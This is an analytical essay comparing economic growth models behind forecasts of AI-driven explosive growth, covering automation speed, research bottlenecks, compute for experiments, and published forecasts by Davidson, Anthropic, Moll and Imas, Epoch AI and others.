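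In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that even the faster scenario is too slow, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because they expect automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider. The piece cites 13 percent growth in 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, apparently from a later draft than the one with 9.6 percent. A change that large between drafts is a reason not to take any of the dates too literally.

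### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The ceiling on research effort rises as machines take over tasks that humans had been doing. Davidson and colleagues can therefore allow for bottlenecks and still get an explosion, provided that machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

If σ = 0.5 and people always move to the tasks that remain, the ceiling is 100 times the original research effort when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, 400 times at 95 percent and 10,000 times at 99 percent. Each halving of the share of tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling. With σ = 0.3, each halving multiplies it by 2.7, and even with σ = 0 it doubles, because people can concentrate on half as many tasks. The ceiling therefore rises without limit as that share approaches zero, however hard it is to substitute one task for another.

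For growth to accelerate, the ceiling must also rise faster than research gets harder. In the software loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, keeping the growth rate constant requires 78 percent more research effort with each doubling of efficiency. The human share of tasks must then shrink by at least 25 percent per doubling if σ = 0.5, by 33 percent if σ = 0.3, and by 44 percent if σ = 0. A low σ therefore makes acceleration harder but doesn't rule it out.

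If AI can never do the last few tasks, this loop cannot produce a singularity, but the ceiling on research effort may still be very high. With 3 percent of research tasks left to people, the ceiling is about 150 times the original effort for σ = 0.3 and 1,100 times for σ = 0.5. Progress could speed up greatly before reaching that ceiling.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, tries to measure this race for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper distinguishes capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (its output per chip on those tasks). The next table applies the model's formula with σ = 0.5 to show total research effort as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

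| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99 percent | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, going from 10 AI researchers per person to 1,000 hardly helps, because people can't keep up with the other half. With only 10 AI researchers per person, raising the share of tasks they can do from 90 to 99 percent also hardly helps, because one person and 10 AI researchers can't do the work of more than 11 workers.

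Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because, on a fixed supply of chips, they are the only way to get more AI researchers. Better capability spreads the existing researchers over more tasks. Without efficiency gains, growth fades as it does with a fixed human workforce.

An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

- The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. This is the r of the software loop.
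- The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when research effort doubles once.

The smaller return determines whether progress eventually accelerates, so a high value of one can't compensate for a low value of the other.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an efficiency return of 1.07. The most direct evidence, the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance, would alone give about 1.4. But it covers few models and a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training.

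Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. Software progress alone would then shrink the share of work done by people by about 69 percent a year. With σ = 0.61, that gives a capability return of 3.45.

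| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both | – | – | 49 percent |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that draw each input at random from a range of plausible values. Growth explodes in 49 percent of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The central estimate for capability is rather optimistic compared with the simulations' median of 2.01, because the simulations often draw a σ below 0.61 or a mix of task lengths that slows automation.

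The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold than the capability return. At the central estimates, reducing the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing σ would remove only 2 percent. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability return is still 1.9 if σ = 0.3 and 1.35 if σ = 0.

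The large difference between Tadepalli's results and those of Jones and Tonetti comes mostly from the speed of automation. The human share of tasks initially shrinks by 1.7 percent a year in Jones and Tonetti's first scenario and 4 percent in their computer scenario, compared with 69 percent in Tadepalli's calibration. Part of this gap is reasonable, because AI research involves less physical work than the whole economy, and its automation started recently.

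But the 69 percent figure extrapolates from 96 tasks for which METR has human completion times, and it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Some short tasks may be hard to automate. For example, an experienced researcher might decide in two minutes to abandon a project, using judgement that no timed test captures. If many research tasks are like that, the human share could shrink much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

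### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and the final training of released models used the other 10 percent.

More researchers could partly make up for scarce computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But some ideas may work only at large scale, and testing those requires large experiments. Whitfill and Wu work out how this affects the software loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assuming that the supply of chips is fixed and AI can do everything a human researcher can. In their model, σ measures how easily research labour and computing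 power can replace each other.

| σ between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share of research > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The first condition is the usual r > 1. If σ is 1 and labour accounts for half of research, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, even β = 0 isn't enough, because the fixed supply of experiments eventually limits research effort. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since constant human research alone would then cause an explosion.

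Until recently, most evidence on σ came from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that the value for labour and capital in US manufacturing, 0.7, is low enough to make a software explosion fizzle out. At that value, unlimited AI researchers would increase research effort about fivefold if labour and computing power are equally important. However, manufacturing is a poor guide to AI companies, and even a fivefold increase would matter a great deal.

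Whitfill and Wu looked for direct evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies began using far more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

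They then repeated the estimate with a different measure of computing power, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. That large response to the price implies σ = 2. But suppose the biggest models also need 100 times as much computing power as before. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times more, yet companies still run as many per researcher, which implies σ = 0.

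The first version has better data, but if raw computing power were the right measure, taking the size of the largest models into account shouldn't have changed the estimate so much. The second version has a serious data problem, because Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate "could be badly wrong".

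The 90 percent figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI implies nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training, instead of one third as much. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates, but a change in the ratio over time would, and the companies haven't published the data needed to check for one.

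The size of the experiments affects the forecast as well as the estimate. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train those models, so the same chips can run more experiments. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, neither becomes scarce, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β for any σ. But if each experiment must use a fixed fraction of the largest training run's compute, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments.

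Bottlenecks can also exist inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computing power, reducing one process's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. Other improvements have limits too. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. This could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion until the easily checked improvements run out.

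Buying more chips allows more experiments, but it does so more slowly than copying software adds AI researchers. If σ is below 1 and experiments are the bottleneck, research effort can eventually grow only as fast as the computing power available for experiments. Software efficiency then grows at r times that rate, which is the ordinary semi-endogenous result with chips in place of people. If this computing power doubled every ten months and r were 1, efficiency would improve about 2.3-fold a year, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. That is slightly slower than the roughly threefold annual improvement of recent years.

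## How published forecasts depend on the choice of model

The table below applies four growth models to three kinds of AI research workforce. In every case, technology initially grows by 2 percent a year, λ = 1, and people still do the production. The semi-endogenous model has β = 3. In the product-proliferation model, a second-generation model, the number of products keeps pace with research effort. In the growth-ceiling model, technology can't grow faster than a fixed rate, however many researchers work at once.

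| Research workforce | First-generation | Semi-endogenous | Product proliferation | Growth ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold once | 20 percent a year permanently | Jumps to 20 percent, then falls back to 2; technology ends up 2.15 times higher | 2 percent in the long run; income ends up 2.15 times higher | Rises to the ceiling at most |
| Doubles every ten months | 128 percent after five years, and still rising | 23 percent after five years, levelling off at 28 | 30 percent from the start | Rises to the ceiling |
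| Grows in proportion to technology | Singularity after 50 years | Fades towards zero | 3 percent | Rises to the ceiling at most |

After the tenfold increase, the workforce resumes growing at 6 percent a year in the semi-endogenous model and stays constant in the others. In the bottom row, the workforce in the product-proliferation model grows in proportion to income. The semi-endogenous entry in that row assumes a returns ratio of one third. If the ratio were above 1, as it may be for AI software, the entry would be a singularity.

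Most published forecasts use a semi-endogenous model. The choice of model hardly affects many of them, because most of the extra growth they predict comes from machines taking over production, and faster research adds little.

### Thirty percent growth by 2100

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent in a year before 2100. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how soon AI might transform the economy.

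Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, which suggests that growth will stay in the low single digits. The longer record suggests that growth will speed up, because growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A simple curve that fits the data back to 10,000 BC reaches infinity by 2047.

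Davidson explains both records with Kremer's feedback loop between ideas and population, which broke down around 1880. Since then, growth has followed the semi-endogenous pattern. AI systems that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more of them. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

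The result depends mainly on whether machines can replace nearly all human labour. If they can, using a different family of models would affect how fast growth accelerates more than whether it accelerates. In the earlier example of machines that build machines, growth starts at 20 percent a year and passes 30 percent after about twenty years, even though technology never improves faster than 2 percent a year.

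The choice of model family matters more for Davidson's other conclusion, that stagnation is also plausible. Without advanced AI, slowing population growth leads to stagnation in a semi-endogenous model, but only to slightly slower growth in a second-generation one.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report and found 30 percent growth very unlikely. He objected, among other things, to the argument that growth might rise tenfold again because it has already risen from 0.3 to 3 percent. That ratio depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical record is much more reliable evidence that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but reaching 30 percent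 would require a rise of nearly 30 points.

Jones also points out that 30 percent annual growth would make people about 700 times richer after 25 years. Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation, so a single generation would have to achieve a gain several times as large. It would also have to replace most buildings, vehicles and skills, against resistance from the people who own them.

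Jones's main objection is that bottlenecks can limit how much automation adds to growth. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent, so even very large improvements in farming now add little to growth. Similarly, self-driving cars could replace every driver without making trips across town any faster. Faster trips would require a new kind of vehicle, and the experiments needed to invent it may be slow. Aghion and colleagues had already shown that such bottlenecks can keep growth steady even when machines do almost everything.

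Davidson accepted that the growth ratio is sensitive to the ancient data, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to dismiss 3 percent growth. Davidson also argued that large gains are possible without new inventions. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already spend more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to $1 million a year would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth.

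This is a good answer to the worry that people would run out of things to buy, but a weaker one to the bottleneck argument, because the rich spend much of their money on other people's time and on land in desirable places. Machines might provide the services but can't provide much of the land. Either way, Davidson and Jones disagree mostly about how completely machines can replace people, and they would still disagree about that whichever family of models they used.

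### Fifteen percent growth by 2030

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a much shorter-term analysis through its Anthropic Institute. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the US economy up to 2030, without giving any of them a probability. It uses the semi-endogenous model, which coauthor Charles Jones proposed, with λ = 1 and a returns ratio of about 0.35.

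| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI (percent) | 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Productivity gain on that work (percent) | – | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| GDP compared with no AI (percent) | – | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth (percent a year) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Growth of the stock of ideas (percent a year) | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.02 |

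Even in the extreme scenario, faster research contributes almost nothing. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Nearly all the additional growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply, and a simple approximation gives the size of that effect:

productivity gain ≈ s × m × d × a

Here s is labour's share of income, m is the share of work that AI could affect, d is the fraction of that work for which people use AI, and a is the logarithm of the productivity gain on each piece of work. In the extreme scenario, the product of these four terms is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent, close to the exact solution of 13.4 percent. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from investment, which makes the capital stock 56 percent larger.

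Changing β would barely affect these results. With β = 0, as in a first-generation model, ideas in the extreme scenario would grow by about 2.05 percent a year instead of 2.02. The difference is small because research has had so little time to add to the stock of ideas that new ones have hardly become harder to find. If a growth ceiling cancelled the effect of the additional research, ideas would grow by 1.67 percent and GDP growth would still be about 15 percent.

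Adoption matters far more. If people used AI for only a fifth of the work it could affect, as in the modest scenario, the productivity gain would fall from about 14 percent to 5 percent. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (NPR, 2026), Korinek said that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. The productivity gain on each task is also very uncertain. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults how much time AI would save on suitable tasks by 2030. The middle half of the answers corresponded to values of *a* from 0.09 to 1.02, an elevenfold range.

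Research plays such a small part because of two assumptions. The first is that the research budget is the same share of GDP as it would be without AI, and is spent on the same mix of machines and human work as in the rest of the economy. Research effort is therefore only about 32 percent higher in the extreme scenario. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, ideas would initially grow by about 17 percent a year in both first-generation and semi-endogenous models, and the choice between them would soon become important.

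The second assumption is that research doesn't improve AI. The model takes AI's abilities in each year as given, so gains from AI systems improving their successors enter only through the assumed value of a. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effects on innovation "likely a lower bound". Anyone who thinks the extreme scenario is likely has therefore already made a judgement about the strength of the software loop, and the model can't be used to test that judgement.

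Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic potential, and Korinek leads its research on the economics of transformative AI. The estimate of how much work AI already affects also comes partly from usage records for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The paper states that its views are the authors' own, and it publishes its equations and assumptions, so readers can replace the numbers they distrust.

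The forecasts in this field aren't very independent of one another. Korinek also wrote the review with Trammell that supplies many of the standard parameter values, and helped develop the semi-endogenous model in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between papers by unconnected researchers would be.

### Why Moll and Imas expect less

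Several people at AI companies have predicted economic growth at least as high as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, mention Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to prepare for the economy to double in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call this a forecast.

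They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. They suspect most people would choose a much lower growth rate if first asked how rich the country will be in 15 years.

This is a useful check on forecasts of sustained growth, but it doesn't rule out a short surge. If an economy grew by 15 percent a year for four years and then by 2 percent a year for eleven, it would be about 2.2 times as large after 15 years. Its growth would average 5.3 percent a year, only slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. Semi-endogenous models predict that a one-time jump in research effort would cause a surge that fades.

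Moll and Imas accept the mathematics of explosive growth. They show that even a modified version of the Solow model, a standard textbook model in which technology improves at a given rate, can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. But they doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending on the automated goods instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials. Companies would need enough customers to justify their investments, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much of what companies produce. Automated research would also have to make technology itself grow explosively.

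Only the last of these conditions depends on the choice of growth model, and double-digit growth over a few years doesn't seem to require explosive growth in technology. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent while the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year. The scenario does assume rapid AI progress, as Moll and Imas could reply, but their case would then depend mainly on slow adoption and bottlenecks.

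Moll has bet money on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho win unless US output per person grows by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, each side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win almost four years before the deadline.

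### How fast automation arrives

Epoch AI's GATE model connects spending on computing power to AI progress, the share of tasks AI can do, and economic output. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model passes 30 percent a year once AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, which makes tasks fairly hard to replace with one another.

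A simplified calculation helps explain how growth can be so fast long before full automation. Suppose labour is the only input, AI supplies unlimited labour on the tasks it can do, and people move to the tasks that remain. The table shows how much output rises and the average growth this adds if automation takes 10 or 30 years.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplied by | Growth over 10 years (percent a year) | Growth over 30 years (percent a year) |
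|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.61 | 5.8 | 19 | 6 |
| 70 percent | 0.61 | 21 | 36 | 11 |
| 50 percent | 0.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 3 |
| 70 percent | 0.3 | 5.6 | 19 | 6 |

These numbers depend only on how much AI automates, how easily tasks replace one another, and how long the change takes. None of them involves an idea production function. If the same automation takes thirty years instead of ten, growth is fast but ordinary rather than explosive.

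Changing the idea production function in GATE could bring the surge forward or delay it, because progress in chips and software determines when AI can do half of all tasks. The change would affect the size of the surge much less. Epoch AI, which built GATE, considers the acceleration in the model's first five years far too aggressive to be plausible, and found that even much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent it. The model is therefore more useful for studying the effects of automation than for predicting its timing.

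Investment becomes more important as automation nears completion, because once machines can do all the work, growth depends mainly on how quickly the economy can build more machines. Cunningham (2025) summarises a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which output grows by about 18 percent a year if AI automates all work within twenty years. If automation takes only five years, output grows by about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. Automating four times as fast makes rapid growth start sooner but barely changes its eventual rate.

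Two semi-endogenous models can produce very different forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, output in 2040 is only about 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which has faster automation and weaker bottlenecks, reaches a singularity within six years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' view that weak links seriously constrain growth.

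### When the forecast is about research itself

The model family matters much more when a forecast concerns the pace of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Korinek and colleagues list that scenario among the accounts to compare with their extreme case. But the group's quantitative model forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how quickly AI will improve afterwards, not GDP.

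In the AI Futures Project's model, software progress depends on coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run). As AI improves, it does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, so the same computing power produces more progress. The model is close to the semi-endogenous family because improvements also get harder to find.

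Suppose coding is no longer a constraint, the number of experiments stays fixed, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. If β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency makes further percentage gains 1.41 times as hard, so progress accelerates only if the same doubling makes each experiment more than 1.41 times as valuable. If β = 1, each experiment has to become more than twice as valuable. If β = 0, as in a first-generation model, any improvement in taste is enough.

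A growth ceiling could prevent lasting acceleration whatever the value of β. Even perfect research taste doesn't shorten a training run that has to last a month, though it could make the run more useful. Nobody can measure research taste well, so its rate of improvement is at least as uncertain as β. The forecast therefore depends on two numbers that past data barely constrain, whereas a GDP forecast for 2030 depends on adoption, which surveys can track from year to year.

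*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century or more of technological progress in a decade, and this forecast also depends on the paper's semi-endogenous model. The forecast could fail if growth has a ceiling, and it would be much too high if most of the additional researchers worked on new products.

### Have forecasters relied too much on one family?

Trammell thinks people in effective altruism, a movement that has funded or carried out much of this research, have "anchored too much on the semi-endogenous view". In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell attributes this partly to the coincidence that Charles Jones, the main proponent of the semi-endogenous model, is also interested in AI and humanity's long-term future. Several of the forecasters, including Davidson and Trammell, also find the model convincing.

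The forecasts discussed above fit this description, but they differ in how much the choice affects them.

| Forecast | How it models research | What mostly decides the result | Effect of using another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | Semi-endogenous | Whether machines can replace nearly all labour | Changes the speed of an explosion, and could remove the prediction of stagnation without AI |
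| Anthropic scenarios (Korinek and colleagues) | Semi-endogenous | Adoption, automation and investment | Almost none by 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | Mainly takes technology as given | Adoption and bottlenecks | Small over 10 to 15 years |
| GATE (Epoch AI) | Semi-endogenous | Speed of automation | Changes the date of the surge more than its size |
| AI Futures Project | Close to semi-endogenous | Whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find | Could make acceleration certain or rule it out |

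*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) offers the best defence against Trammell's charge. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed many kinds of growth model and found that explosive growth is a common prediction once AI can replace people in nearly all tasks. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. They consider widespread automation followed by such growth about as likely as not this century. Davidson had also found that a wide range of models predicted explosive growth.

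Erdil and Besiroglu identify three ways AI could cause explosive growth. First, if AI workers can do everything people do, the economy can expand labour and capital together, and better technology then produces increasing returns. This is the only one of the three that relies on continuing research. Second, the AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population has. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would raise output sharply, even if output growth later slowed.

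Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, says that rapid automation could cause a short surge even if people still had to do some of the work. It adds that the strength of this argument is unclear because nobody knows how much more productive AI will be than people at the tasks it takes over.

So Trammell's criticism is weak against forecasts that assume nearly complete automation. Even in the growth-ceiling model, output accelerates when machines do all the production, but without a singularity. The criticism is much stronger when AI takes over research but people still run the factories, hospitals and shops. The first table covers this case, and in it the same workforce can produce anything from no lasting change to a singularity. The economy may also reach this stage first, since AI companies are automating their own research before most other work.

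Agreement between many models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share the assumption that machines can replace people almost everywhere. Erdil and Besiroglu say that high confidence in the prediction is unwarranted, partly because it applies the models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a similar criticism of both their review and Davidson's report, and describes the two as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu also have a stake in the subject, because in 2025 they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

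Trammell finds that most second-generation models imply enormous gains from making fewer products. This is a good reason to give them less weight, and it partly justifies forecasters' preference for the model in which research gets harder. Trammell still thinks that growing difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher, and is reluctant to ignore the many growth theorists who prefer the second-generation explanation. That position seems about right. It was reasonable for forecasters to favour one model, but most presented results from that model alone, which makes the range of possible outcomes look too narrow in both directions.

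They could also have tried explanations from outside the main families. Trammell mentions a 2007 model by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos, in which a larger economy has more researchers but also more rent-seeking, such as companies spending money to protect their monopolies. Suppose growth is proportional to the ratio of research to rent-seeking. If AI multiplied both by ten, growth would stay the same, but if it multiplied only research by ten, growth would rise tenfold.

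Trammell also mentions a suggestion by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that red tape and cultural changes have made researchers less productive. Even if this explanation fitted the past equally well, it would lead to a very different forecast. Suppose that worsening institutions reduce each researcher's productivity by 6 percent a year, regardless of how advanced technology is. A workforce growing by 6 percent a year then sustains 2 percent growth, as in the semi-endogenous example. If AI suddenly multiplied that workforce by ten, growth would jump to 20 percent and stay there. In the semi-endogenous model, growth would also jump to 20 percent, but it would halve within two years because the faster progress would itself make research harder.

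Red tape probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since chip designers face relatively little of it and have still needed more and more researchers to maintain their pace. But if it explains even part of the decline, semi-endogenous forecasts overstate how quickly a surge in AI research would fade.

Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, proposes another reason why growth has stayed steady despite better AI. In this theory, AI's abilities and the technological frontier end up growing at the same rate, so productivity growth can remain stable for a long time. But AI's absolute abilities keep rising until they reach a threshold at which AI can innovate without people. The economy then moves either to a much higher constant growth rate or to growth that accelerates forever. Productivity growth can look equally stable just before the threshold and decades before it, so growth statistics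 alone would give little warning.
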